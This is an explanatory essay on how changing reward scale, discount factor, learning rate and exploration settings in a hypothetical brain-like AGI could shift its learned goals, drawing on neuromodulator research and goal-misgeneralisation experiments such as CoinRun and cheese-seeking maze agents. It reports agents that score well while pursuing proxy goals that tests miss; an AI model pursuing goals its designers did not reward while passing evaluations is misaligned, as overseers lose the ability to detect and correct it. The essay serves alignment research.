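# How Far the Neuromodulatory Settings of a Brain-Like AI Can Be Changed Before Its Learned Goals Drift

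## Brain-like learning agents and the four settings that govern them

Brain-like artificial general intelligence, or brain-like AGI, is a hypothetical kind of AI that would match human abilities by using learning principles like those of the human brain. It would start with very little knowledge, build a model of the world from experience, and come to want things because an innate reward system had reinforced them.

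Four numbers control how a brain-like agent learns and chooses: how large its rewards are, how steeply it discounts later rewards, how fast it revises its estimates, and how often it tries something other than the option it currently rates highest. In animals, chemicals that spread widely through the brain, such as dopamine and serotonin, may adjust similar numbers. An AI's designer might want to adjust them too, to make the agent learn faster or plan further ahead, but the agent might then pursue different goals. The question is how far each number can move before that happens. No known experiment has answered it by varying all four in one brain-like agent and measuring which goals it then pursues. The available evidence comes from mathematics about simple agents, simulations, experiments on animals and people, and a good deal of analogy, and it matters which of these supports a given claim.

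### A robot at a fork

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Reward is only a number that one part of the system passes to the part that learns. For example, a small robot begins every trip at a fork. Going left takes it straight to a weak charger, which gives a reward of 2. Going right takes it down a passage to a strong charger, which gives a reward of 3, but two steps later. At the start, the robot has no information about either charger.

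What it learns is a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from each place or action. The standard definition, which Doya (1999), in *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, sets out in a few lines, is an expected sum over the future:

V = expected value of r(now) + γ·r(one step later) + γ²·r(two steps later) + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, the strong charger is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.43 from the fork and the weak one is worth 2, so a robot with accurate values ranks right above left.

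It reaches accurate values by correcting its mistakes. After each step it computes a reward prediction error, δ (delta), which is the reward it received plus the discounted value of where it now stands, minus the value it had expected:

δ = r + γ·V(next) − V(previous)

Then it moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new evidence:

V := V + α·δ

Here α (alpha) is the learning rate. Suppose it is 0.1 and all values begin at zero. The first trip left produces an error of 2 and raises the value of "left" to 0.2. The second produces an error of 1.8 and raises it to 0.38. With more trips, the value approaches 2 and the error shrinks. Learning about the right-hand side takes longer, because value spreads back from the charger by only one step per trip. The first trip down the passage raises only the value of the last stretch, to 0.3. The second raises the value of the stretch before it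 to 0.027. On the third trip, the choice "right" at the fork first gains value, about 0.002. That value will settle at 2.43 if the robot keeps going right.

That "if" depends on how the robot chooses. A common rule, softmax, turns values into probabilities:

P(right) = exp(β·V(right)) / [exp(β·V(left)) + exp(β·V(right))]

The inverse temperature β (beta) sets how strictly choice follows value. Once the values have settled at 2 and 2.43, a robot goes right 61 per cent of the time if β is 1 and 90 per cent of the time if β is 5. If β is 0, it chooses at random. A lower β makes choices more random, so the robot explores more.

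Reward scale comes in before any of this. It is a multiplier on every r, applied before the robot computes δ.

Engineers have rules of thumb for the other three settings. *Meta-Learning*, a chapter in an online textbook from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), suggests setting α to about 1/N for an agent that should average over its last N experiences, so an α of 0.1 averages over roughly ten. If the goal is about n steps away, γ should be about 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for a ten-step task. β is usually annealed, which means it starts low, while the agent has most things still to learn, and rises as the agent's value estimates become reliable. If the environment never changes, α can also fall over time, as 1/t after t experiences, which gives every past experience equal weight.

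All of this is arithmetic or standard engineering, and the arithmetic holds for any agent that runs these equations. Whether brains run anything like them is an empirical question.

### Which chemical might set which number

Settings that work for one task often fail on another, and a human expert usually has to find good ones by trial and error. Doya started from this problem. Even very primitive animals cope with unfamiliar surroundings without an expert to tune them, so he inferred that the brain must adjust its own learning settings, an ability he called metalearning. He proposed that neuromodulators do this. Small groups of cells deep in the brain release these chemicals across very wide areas, which makes them a reasonable way to deliver a number that many circuits need at the same time.

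He proposed that dopamine carries the reward prediction error δ, serotonin sets the discount factor γ, noradrenaline sets the inverse temperature β, and acetylcholine sets the learning rate α. He published the full proposal in 2002.

No chemical on this list corresponds to reward scale, and dopamine, the obvious stand-in, is an awkward fit. If every reward is doubled, the robot's values settle at twice their old level. Doubling every prediction error instead changes the update to V := V + α·2δ, which is the same as doubling α, so the values reach their old level sooner and stay there. A drug that boosts dopamine might do either, or something messier, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about reward scale from drug studies.

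However, dopamine's role as a carrier of prediction errors is the best supported of the four matches. Recordings that Wolfram Schultz reviewed in 1998 showed dopamine cells in the midbrain behaving much as δ should, and OIST treats this as established. The main complication is that there may be more than one such signal. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each signalling to a different compartment of the fly's learning centre, according to an essay on brain-inspired AI in the magazine Asterisk.

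In *Acetylcholine = Learning rate (aka plasticity)*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, explains that dopamine is an input to the brain's learning rule, the reward prediction error δ, rather than the learning rate α. People sometimes confuse the two because more dopamine often goes with more learning. The update multiplies α by δ, so raising either one produces a bigger change, and an experimenter who looks only at the amount of learning cannot tell which of them moved. But dopamine can swing above or below its baseline, as an error signal must to register both pleasant surprises and disappointments, whereas a learning rate cannot sensibly go below zero. The brain also does a great deal of learning by predicting what it is about to see and hear, and that learning has a rate but involves no reward prediction error. The distinction matters to someone who wants to alter an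 agent without altering its goals, because a higher α makes the agent learn every lesson faster, good or bad, while extra dopamine pushes the lesson itself towards "more of this".

Serotonin has the longest and most confusing experimental record. The early results fit Doya's theory well. Serotonin cells in a brainstem area called the dorsal raphe fired more while rats waited for food or water. When experimenters activated such cells with light (optogenetics), mice waited longer for a delayed reward. *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations* (Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki, 2021) reviews this work. It includes what is probably the closest test of the discount factor, in which animals chose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Silencing the cells at the moment of decision made the animals more impulsive, and activating them made the animals less impulsive.

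However, the extra patience was greatest when a reward was very likely but its timing was uncertain, which a plain change in γ does not predict. It also depended on where in the brain the serotonin arrived. Stimulating serotonin nerve endings in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, did not increase waiting, though it shifted choices towards the larger, later reward. To reproduce the waiting data, Doya and colleagues assumed that serotonin makes a mouse overestimate the chance that food is coming at all. A mouse that waits because it is confident looks exactly like one that waits because it discounts the future less, but the confident mouse has changed a belief rather than how it weighs outcomes.

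Serotonin also seems to affect how fast animals learn. Neuroscience News' *Computational Model Analysis Reveals Serotonin Speeds Learning* describes a foraging experiment in which mice that chose again after a short pause repeated a choice that had just been rewarded and dropped one that had not. After a long pause, they drew on the outcomes of several earlier trials, as a reinforcement learner would. In these choices, stimulating serotonin cells had clearly sped up learning. In a rival theory, *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine* (Daw, Kakade and Dayan, 2002) suggested that the steady level of serotonin tracks the long-run average reward, while the steady level of dopamine tracks the average punishment.

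Doya no longer holds that each chemical controls only one setting. In the 2021 review, Doya and colleagues conjecture that serotonin signals how much time and how many resources are available. An animal with time to spare should learn gradually, explore more and look further ahead, so serotonin alone would shift α, β and γ together. They acknowledge that many observations do not fit this conjecture. The foraging result seems to be one of them, since serotonin made the mice learn faster when, under the conjecture, they should have learned more slowly.

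Noradrenaline's effect on exploration seems to depend on timing. Short bursts from the locus coeruleus, the brainstem nucleus that supplies it, seem to help an animal settle on the best response, while steady activity seems to promote trying other options. This is consistent with OIST's account of noradrenaline as a control on exploration, but if so, more noradrenaline could either raise or lower β. Yu and Dayan proposed different roles in 2005, with noradrenaline signalling unexpected uncertainty and acetylcholine signalling uncertainty the animal has already learned to expect.

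Acetylcholine seems to fit its assigned role fairly well, though Byrnes says he read the literature only quickly. Blocking one family of its receptors causes severe amnesia for new events. Stimulating acetylcholine fibres that run to the amygdala makes animals learn faster. People who took scopolamine, a drug that blocks acetylcholine, performed normally on tasks that used working memory or facts they already knew, but worse on tasks that required storing something new. They also reacted more slowly. Byrnes expects side effects like that, because evolution can use the same chemical to control whatever else should happen when an animal is alert and learning quickly.

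A recent survey, *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks* (Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2025), takes a similar view of all four neuromodulators. It describes their relation to tasks as "many-to-one", with several chemicals contributing to each kind of learning. Doya's table of correspondences is best taken as a useful first guess, good for dopamine, decent for acetylcholine and shaky for the other two. A programmer can still write α, β, γ and a reward multiplier as four separate variables and change one at a time. But medication has probably changed several settings at once in a person taking it, which limits what anyone can conclude from such cases.

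### A design with two subsystems

The robot at the fork has four settings and almost no goals. The most developed account of how a brain-like AGI would acquire richer goals is Byrnes's series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) describes the human brain as running a "yet-to-be-invented variation on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning". A model-based agent learns how its world works and uses that knowledge to plan. Programs of this general type exist, such as DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero, but they are far from general intelligence. What follows is therefore a proposal about machines that do not yet exist, and it rests on a contested theory of the brain.

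*Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*, the third post in the series, divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a steering subsystem, which does not. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume, and its outputs early in life are close to random. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and evolution has largely fixed its wiring. It runs innate reactions, such as goosebumps in the cold, and sends the learning subsystem its rewards. Byrnes argues that squirrels grow up to bury nuts and humans to seek status mostly because similar learning machinery receives different rewards. In an AGI, programmers would write the reward function and could put anything into it, including drives that no animal has ever had.

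The steering subsystem has its own crude senses but no access to learned concepts. It can detect a sweet taste or a looming shape, but it cannot recognise debt, popularity or soy sauce. Yet people care deeply about debt and popularity. The Asterisk essay gives the example of feeling shame after making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. Old, hard-wired circuitry produces the shame, even though it lacks the concept of a scientist. Byrnes explains this with a large set of learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns which patterns of thought tend to come before a particular innate reaction, such as crying or flinching, and one of them predicts how good or bad a thought is overall. These predictors allow abstract ideas to influence behaviour.

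The learning subsystem learns in two separate ways. It improves its world-model by predicting its next sensory inputs, which requires no reward. It improves its value function, which in such an agent amounts roughly to its desires, by comparing predicted with actual reward. OIST cites a human experiment that separated the two. Students at Caltech first learned their way around a branching set of states without any rewards. The experimenters then revealed what each end point was worth, and the students had to find the right sequence of actions. Byrnes argues that desire depends on reward in MuZero too, and that if its reward were always zero, it would keep making random moves, because nothing in the world-model alone favours one outcome over another.

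In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes an agent with desires and a little demon that edits them. If the agent desires an outcome by 10 points and the outcome brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers the desire. The demon understands nothing about the world and follows a crude rule, such as adjusting the appeal of whatever the agent was thinking about when the surprise came. The agent makes plans to get what it desires, which need not be reward. A desire that forms early and predicts reward well tends to persist. For example, someone who learned as a child that sweets are good wants sweets. If that person later learns that certain brain signals predict the same pleasure, they need not start to crave the signals, because the sweets already account for the reward, so the prediction error is near zero and the demon has nothing to correct.

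In this design, the four settings do not all act on the whole system. Reward scale and γ affect how the agent learns desires, but not how it learns to predict sensory input. A designer could also give the world-model and the value function different learning rates (α), whereas acetylcholine seems to act wherever the brain learns. Byrnes also proposes that the steering subsystem sends settings of this kind to particular parts of the learning subsystem, so calling them "global" is a simplification even in his own scheme.

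The claim that the cortex learns from scratch divides the field. Byrnes thinks computational neuroscientists in the tradition of Randall O'Reilly would mostly accept it, while evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would reject it because they hold that evolution built specialised modules into the cortex. The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to the theory and reports suggestive evidence from a 2023 survey of the mouse brain, which found a disproportionate share of the brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where elaborate innate rules should be if the theory is correct. The essay still calls the theory far from validated in its details. The dispute matters a little less for AGI than for neuroscience, since engineers could build a two-part system whether or not the brain is one.

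### Expression, acquisition and retention

Changing a setting can matter in three ways, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

Changing a setting can change how existing goals are expressed. Lowering β in the trained robot, whose values are 2 and 2.43, makes it turn left more often, though it still ranks the strong charger higher. If someone restores β before the robot has learned anything new, its old habits return on the next trip. In Byrnes's account, hunger works in a similar way. The hypothalamus adds weight to plans that end in eating when the body needs food, and subtracts weight from the same plans after a large meal, with no relearning needed in between.

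A setting can also change which goals the agent acquires next. If an untrained robot has a very high β and its first trip happens to go left, left then has a value of 0.2 while right still has a value of zero. Because the robot follows its values so strictly, it will almost never make the three trips down the passage needed for "right" to gain any value. It ends up seeking the weak charger, even though the reward function and the chargers have not changed. After β is restored, the robot still has to collect the missing experience.

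Retention, meaning how long an acquired goal lasts once rewards stop supporting it, depends most directly on the learning rate α. If the strong charger breaks down, each fruitless visit removes a fraction α of the value the robot attaches to the last stretch of the passage. At α = 0.1, that value falls below half after seven visits, and at α = 0.5, a single visit halves it. If the robot stops going there, nothing in these equations erases the remaining value, so a goal can persist after its reward is gone because the agent never checks.

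One adjustment can act through more than one of these channels. Lowering β in the trained robot immediately makes its choices more random, and the extra trips it then makes affect what it values.

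## How goal drift is defined and measured, and why test scores do not show it

Suppose the robot recharges at the strong charger less often than before. It may have become worse at getting down the passage, it may be choosing more randomly, or it may now rank the weak charger higher. Only a change in ranking is goal drift, and a count of recharges alone cannot distinguish it from the other two explanations.

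### What counts as drift

To measure drift, an experimenter lists some outcomes, measures how the agent ranks them at a baseline setting, then changes the setting and measures the ranking again. The agent ranks outcome A above outcome B if it chooses A more than half of the time when it could easily get either. Its goals have drifted if at least one pair of outcomes has swapped places. The tolerance range is the largest interval around the baseline setting in which no pair swaps places.

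The result depends on which outcomes are on the list. An agent can keep its old order among chargers while it comes to value something that isn't listed, so a wide tolerance range on a short list means little. The result also depends on how close the outcomes are in value. The robot values its two chargers at 2.43 and 2, so a modest disturbance could reverse their order, but almost nothing would if the second charger were worth 0.1. A swap between two nearly equal outcomes may also do little harm, so it is worth reporting both whether the ranking changed and how much the agent has lost, measured by its original values.

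The description of an outcome has to include when it arrives. A robot might pass over a strong charger at the end of a long corridor but still choose a strong charger over a weak one when both are next to it. Changing the discount factor could reverse the first choice without affecting the second, so the two results need separate entries on the list.

A ranking taken immediately after the change shows how the setting affects the expression of existing goals. A ranking taken after more learning also reflects any effect on how goals are acquired and retained, so the same setting may have a wide tolerance range over an hour and a narrow one over a year. To study acquisition alone, the experimenter has to train separate agents from scratch, some at the baseline and some at the new setting. Each setting needs several agents, because chance can lead identical learners to different goals, as it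 did with the robot whose first trip happened to go left.

### Telling a changed goal from lost skill or random choice

The most direct test is a forced choice. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave one to a neural network trained to navigate mazes in a simple video game. During training, the only rewarded object was a yellow diagonal line. They then put a yellow gem and a red diagonal line in each maze, so the network had to choose between the old colour and the old shape. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, leaving out cases where the red line was in the way. Every reward in training had been consistent with either choice, so no training score could have predicted the result.

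Forced choices can distinguish random choice from a reversed ranking. As β falls, the robot's choices approach 50:50, but it still favors the same charger, whereas a robot that has reversed its ranking picks the other charger most of the time. The more random the choices are, the more of them are needed to measure the ranking. Fewer than ten choices will usually reveal the robot's preference when β is 5, but it takes 80 to 90 to distinguish the same preference from chance when β is 1.

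To rule out lost skill, the experimenter can put both outcomes within easy reach and record which one the agent heads for, even if it fails to arrive. Both outcomes should also be visible and certain, because an overconfident mouse can look patient.

With more than a few outcomes, it helps to turn the choices into preference scores. A standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each outcome a score s and fits the scores to the observed choices:

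log [P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = s(A) − s(B)

This inverts the softmax rule. For an agent that follows softmax, the difference between two scores equals β times the difference between the two values. The scores of the robot's chargers therefore differ by 0.43 when β is 1 and by 2.15 when β is 5, although its values are the same. Choices alone cannot distinguish a doubled β from doubled values. However, a change in β multiplies every gap by the same factor. If three outcomes have scores of 4, 2 and 0 and later have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent is only choosing more randomly. If they later have scores of 2, 1.8 and 0, the agent now values the second outcome almost as much as the first. Fitted scores can therefore reveal drift before the agent's preference between any two outcomes reverses. The method assumes that each outcome has one fixed score, and no such scores exist for an agent that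 prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

A third tool is to score the same behaviour twice, once by the intended goal and once by a proxy goal. A proxy goal is one that called for much the same behaviour as the intended goal during training but can call for different behaviour elsewhere. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, did this with simulated mice that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was nearly always in the top-left corner. They moved the cheese and measured how much reward each mouse would have earned for reaching the cheese and for reaching the corner, though they had never rewarded any mouse for reaching the corner. A mouse that has lost its skill or is moving at random should do badly on both scores, whereas one that misses the cheese but still reaches the corner efficiently has a different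 goal. The weakness of this method is that someone has to guess the proxy, so a mouse that had learned a goal nobody thought to test, such as seeking the longest wall, would look merely incompetent.

Langosco and colleagues also tried a more general test, which uses an agent's path to estimate the probability that it was pursuing some goal from a list rather than following fixed rules with no goal. In a small grid, this probability was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's former location and 0.07 for a path from a policy that knew only one route and otherwise wandered. The researchers generated these paths themselves, so the result checks the calculation and is not a finding about trained agents. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger worlds. Different goals can also fit the same behaviour equally well, and an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor may infer a goal that the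 agent does not have.

### What the large studies of settings measured

Machine-learning researchers call such settings hyperparameters and have studied them on a large scale because small changes can ruin an agent's performance. But performance scores do not show goal drift, so these studies may not show how far the settings can be changed before an agent's goals drift.

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much an algorithm's results depend on tuning it separately for each task. They rescaled scores so that each task's 5th percentile became 0 and its 95th became 1. Their sensitivity measure is the average score when every task gets its own best settings, minus the average score of the best single choice of settings for all tasks. For example, if one choice scores 1.0 and 0.2 on two tasks and another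 scores 0.4 and 0.9, separate tuning averages 0.95. The better single choice averages 0.65, so the sensitivity is 0.30.

They applied the measure to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates value. In more than 4.3 million runs, they trained simulated bodies to move in five tasks, using 625 combinations of four settings: the actor's learning rate, the critic's learning rate, a bonus for choosing randomly, and how far back the agent spreads credit for a reward. The bonus works somewhat like a lower β. They did not vary the discount factor.

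They also tested six kinds of normalisation, which rescale numbers inside the algorithm. Three of these rescale the advantage, a measure of how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour, so that the size of a task's rewards matters less. All three raised the best attainable score. They also raised sensitivity, though many practitioners had expected them to make tuning easier. With two of them, sensitivity rose more than performance. None of the six methods clearly raised performance while lowering sensitivity.

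A setting that works well in one situation may work badly in another. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, ran about 108,000 experiments with two related agents on 26 Atari games. For each hyperparameter, they ranked the candidate values by final score and checked whether the ranking stayed the same when something else changed. It mostly held when they swapped one agent for the other, but mostly changed when they gave the agents a hundred times as much experience, and it changed most from game to game. The best values for batch size, the number of stored experiences the agent learns from at once, could be the worst in another game. Even a tiny constant meant only to prevent numerical errors needed retuning when the amount of experience changed. The experiments did not measure goals, but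 if goals behave at all like scores in this respect, a tolerance range found in one environment will not carry over to the next.

Two more recent studies come closer to the question of drift because they tested what happens when conditions change after training. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained teams of agents to control robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. They varied 15 hyperparameters one at a time, including the discount factor (0.9, 0.95 or 0.99) and learning rates that differed by a factor of 100. Then they disturbed the agents' observations, their actions or the environment, for a total of 82,620 experiments. Settings that scored best without disturbance could score worse with it, and the link between scores in the two conditions weakened as the disturbances grew.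 High learning rates for the critic consistently helped, while PopArt, a common method of rescaling value estimates, could hurt.

In *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters*, Kong, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained 9,600 models to control simulated robots in one physics simulator and tested them in another. They varied the discount factor from 0.8 to 0.999 and the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.01, along with two other settings for each algorithm. A lower discount factor generally went with a smaller drop in score between simulators, and so did a higher learning rate in three of the four algorithms. In one algorithm, combining a low learning rate with a high discount factor produced drops of more than 400 to 500 points, while the opposite combination produced almost no drop.

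A robot that falls over in a new simulator has probably lost its skill and not its goal, but its score would drop by the same amount either way, so this result does not show that far-sighted, slow-learning agents have fragile goals. A small drop is not necessarily a good sign either, since a robot that does equally badly in both simulators has a drop of zero. For the models closest to the settings that Kong and colleagues predicted would be best, the average drop was about −133, meaning they scored higher on average in the new simulator.

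*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the recent studies, but its setup is the least brain-like. It covers 162,864 policies trained with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. All the training was offline, meaning that the agents learned from fixed sets of recordings. Some algorithms learned from the rewards in the recordings, and others only imitated the recorded behaviour. None of the agents explored, so the study cannot show how exploration shapes a goal. The agents trained by imitation also may not have acquired anything like a value function.

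Omi and colleagues found that in 92 per cent of 731 pairings of algorithm and dataset, scores varied more between hyperparameter choices than between random seeds. But among the best quarter of choices, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Many quite different settings therefore led to nearly the same score.

| Study | Kind of learning | Which of the four settings varied | What was measured |
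|---|---|---|---|
| Adkins and colleagues | Trial and error, simulated bodies | Learning rate, exploration; also normalisation of advantages | Average score during training |
| Obando-Ceron and colleagues | Trial and error, Atari games | Learning rate, exploration, discount factor; reward size only by clipping | Final score |
| Li and colleagues | Trial and error, teams of agents | Learning rate, exploration, discount factor; also rescaling of value estimates | Score with and without disturbances |
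| Kong and colleagues | Trial and error, simulated robots | Learning rate, discount factor; exploration in one algorithm | Difference in score between two simulators |
| Omi and colleagues | Offline learning and imitation | Learning rate; discount factor in some algorithms | Score relative to the recorded behaviour |

A plateau like the one Omi and colleagues found does not show that an agent can be adjusted safely, because a score measures only how much reward the agent's behaviour earned in the test. Two goals that lead to the same behaviour there get the same score. As a designer moves a setting along the plateau, the agent could therefore begin to acquire a different goal without any change in the curve.

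### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. Drift is a change in the agent's goal between one neuromodulatory setting and another. An agent could learn the same wrong goal at every setting and never drift, or drift from a wrong goal to the right one. But the same tests detect both, and experiments on misgeneralisation show most clearly that an agent can score well while pursuing the wrong goal.

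The classic demonstration used CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the team placed the coin randomly, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In the training levels, running to the coin and running to the far right would have earned identical scores.

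The coin had some influence on the agents, which missed it slightly less often than they would have if it had been invisible. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents were much more likely to learn to pursue it.

Langosco and colleagues then showed the agent's critic 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. The critic assigned much higher value to the end of the level than to anywhere else, and the coin made no detectable difference, so the critic had also learned the wrong goal. Its goal differed slightly from the actor's, however. When the team made the end wall permeable, the critic gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall and kept going in all 114 trials in which it got that far. The experiment shows that a learned value function and learned behaviour can point to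 different goals in the same agent, so when monitoring a brain-like agent it is safer to test both than to rely on the value function. PPO agents do not plan with a world-model, and an agent that did might follow its values more closely.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy can score nearly perfectly in training while pursuing only a proxy goal, if few training levels distinguish that goal from the intended one. Suppose the return on every level is between 0 and 1. On most levels, pursuing the proxy goal perfectly also achieves the intended goal perfectly, but on a small share p, called distinguishing levels, it may not. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on most levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is at most p below the best possible. If training only ensures that the average return is within ε (epsilon) of the best possible,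 such a policy can meet that standard whenever p is no larger than ε. For example, if distinguishing levels make up 1 per cent of training and a policy is 2 per cent short of perfect, we cannot tell from its score whether it learned the wrong goal.

The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. It also suggests one way a neuromodulatory setting could affect goals. If the learning rate is too high for the agent's values to settle, or too low for them to settle before training ends, the agent ends up further from the best possible score. That increases ε, so more wrong goals fit within it. This is an inference from the theorem that the experiments did not test.

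A second theorem concerns a different training method, minimax regret, in which an adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is high and the agent tries to keep its worst-case regret low. Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep moving the cheese away from the corner until the agent learns to pursue it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable falls short by at most ε on any mix of the same levels. The guarantee assumes that the adversary finds the worst levels and that the reward there is correct.

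They tested both methods in three kinds of maze. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in the second, it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for the chests. Keys were scarce in most of the training mazes of this third kind, so a tendency to collect them did little harm. They varied the share of distinguishing mazes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

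Under ordinary training, mice learned the wrong goal in the corner and key mazes until about 10 per cent of training mazes were distinguishing. In the dish mazes, 1 per cent was enough for them to learn the right goal. Scores on the ordinary mazes were high almost throughout and did not reveal the difference, but the double scoring did. As the share of distinguishing mazes fell, the mice got less cheese when it was away from the usual place, but they reached the corner or the dish more often. In the key mazes, they carried more keys than they could use.

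The adversarial methods did better in most cases. All of them trained mice to seek the cheese in the corner mazes when only 1 per cent of mazes were distinguishing. The strongest version worked at every nonzero share tested, but it needed an exact calculation of the best possible return, which is rarely available in practice. When it estimated that return from the mouse's own past successes, it did worse than ordinary training in the key mazes. The mouse seldom did well there by luck, so the method underestimated how much better it could do.

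A mouse that usually seeks the cheese may not do so everywhere. The team tested individual mice in 122 versions of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was, and found that a mouse that otherwise did well could fail when the cheese was in certain positions. A pairwise test in one or two places could easily miss these blind spots.

None of these experiments tested whether changing a neuromodulatory setting changed the goal. The discount factor was 0.999 in both the 2022 and 2025 experiments. At that value, a reward at the end of a 128-step maze keeps about 88 per cent of its weight, so the mice had little reason to prefer a nearer outcome. The 2022 experiments used a learning rate of 0.0005 and an exploration bonus of 0.01, with normalised rewards. The 2025 experiments used a learning rate of 0.00005 and an exploration bonus of 0.001, or 0.01 in the key mazes. The learning rates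 differ tenfold, but the games and training mixtures also differ, so comparing the results would not isolate the learning rate's effect.

An experimenter could fairly easily adapt the 2025 design to measure a tolerance range by keeping the share of distinguishing mazes fixed and varying the learning rate, discount factor, exploration bonus or reward scale. The range would end where mice given a choice between the cheese and the corner began to choose the corner more than half the time. Brown and Young's maze experiments are relevant to exploration, but a full version would have to vary all four settings, alone and in combination.

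## Reward scale: uniform changes, uneven changes and shifts of the baseline

Of the four settings, only reward scale comes with a theorem that protects goals. If a designer multiplies every reward by the same positive number, whichever policy was best before the change is still best after it. (A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions.) To prove this, call the multiplier c and write V(π) for the value of following policy π. With the new rewards, that value becomes

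V′(π) = expected value of c·r(now) + γ·c·r(one step later) + γ²·c·r(two steps later) + … = c·V(π)

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number c also multiplies the value of every policy by c. If policy A was worth more than policy B, it still is, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. This holds in any environment, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) states.

A simple learner also reaches the same goals in the same way when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number, c. Suppose the robot starts with all its values at zero. Its first prediction error is c times as large, and so is every update that follows, so its values are always exactly c times what they would have been. If it always takes the option with the highest value, it makes the same choices in the same order, whether its chargers give rewards of 2 and 3 or 2,000 and 3,000.

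That argument holds only if the robot never chooses at random and has learned nothing before the change. The multiplier must also be the same for every drive and for gains and losses, and the designer must not add anything to the reward or subtract anything from it. A realistic brain-like agent would probably break several of these conditions.

### When choice is partly random

Suppose the robot now chooses between a blue charger worth 1.0 and a green one worth 0.8. Under the softmax rule, its choice probabilities depend only on β times the gap between the two values. With β at 5, that product is 1, and the robot picks blue 73 per cent of the time. If all rewards triple and the robot relearns its values, that rises to 95 per cent. If rewards instead fall to a fifth, it drops to 55 per cent. Tripling β or dividing it by five would give the same percentages. Adding the same constant to every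 value leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that no other transformation does.

Once values have settled, changing the reward scale has the same effect on choices as changing the inverse temperature, β. A new β affects the next choice, whereas a new reward scale takes effect gradually as the robot updates its learned values. Neither causes goal drift in this example, since the robot favours blue at every scale.

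Agents that are rewarded for randomness are less protected against uniform changes in reward scale. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent earns its ordinary reward plus a bonus of 1/β times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how random they are. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which changes to a reward function leave different kinds of policy unchanged. They found that uniform scaling preserves ordinary optimal policies but not maximum-entropy ones. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that rescaling the rewards rescales such an agent's preferences only approximately.

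Shrinking every reward by the same factor can reverse the robot's preferences. Suppose one room has a blue charger worth 1.0 and another has two identical green chargers worth 0.8 each. In the green room, the robot can choose between the chargers at random, which earns it a bonus of ln 2 / 5, or about 0.14. Ignoring discounting, the green room is therefore worth 0.94 and the blue room 1.0. If every reward is halved, the blue room is worth 0.5 and the green room 0.4 + 0.14 = 0.54, so the robot prefers the green room, and further learning will not change that preference. The order reverses once rewards fall below about 69 per cent of their original size, but raising rewards never reverses it.

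In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained simulated robots with a maximum-entropy algorithm and found it particularly sensitive to reward scale. On a four-legged robot called Ant, small rewards left the agent choosing almost uniformly at random, so it failed to exploit what it had learned. With large rewards it learned quickly at first, but then its choices became nearly deterministic and it got stuck with a mediocre way of moving. Reward scale was the only setting they found that needed tuning for each task. They used a scale of 5 for four of the tasks and 10 or 20 for two versions of a humanoid.

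In a follow-up, *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) found that standard benchmark robots all learned well with reward scales between about 1 and 10. But a simulated Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, needed rewards roughly a hundred times larger.

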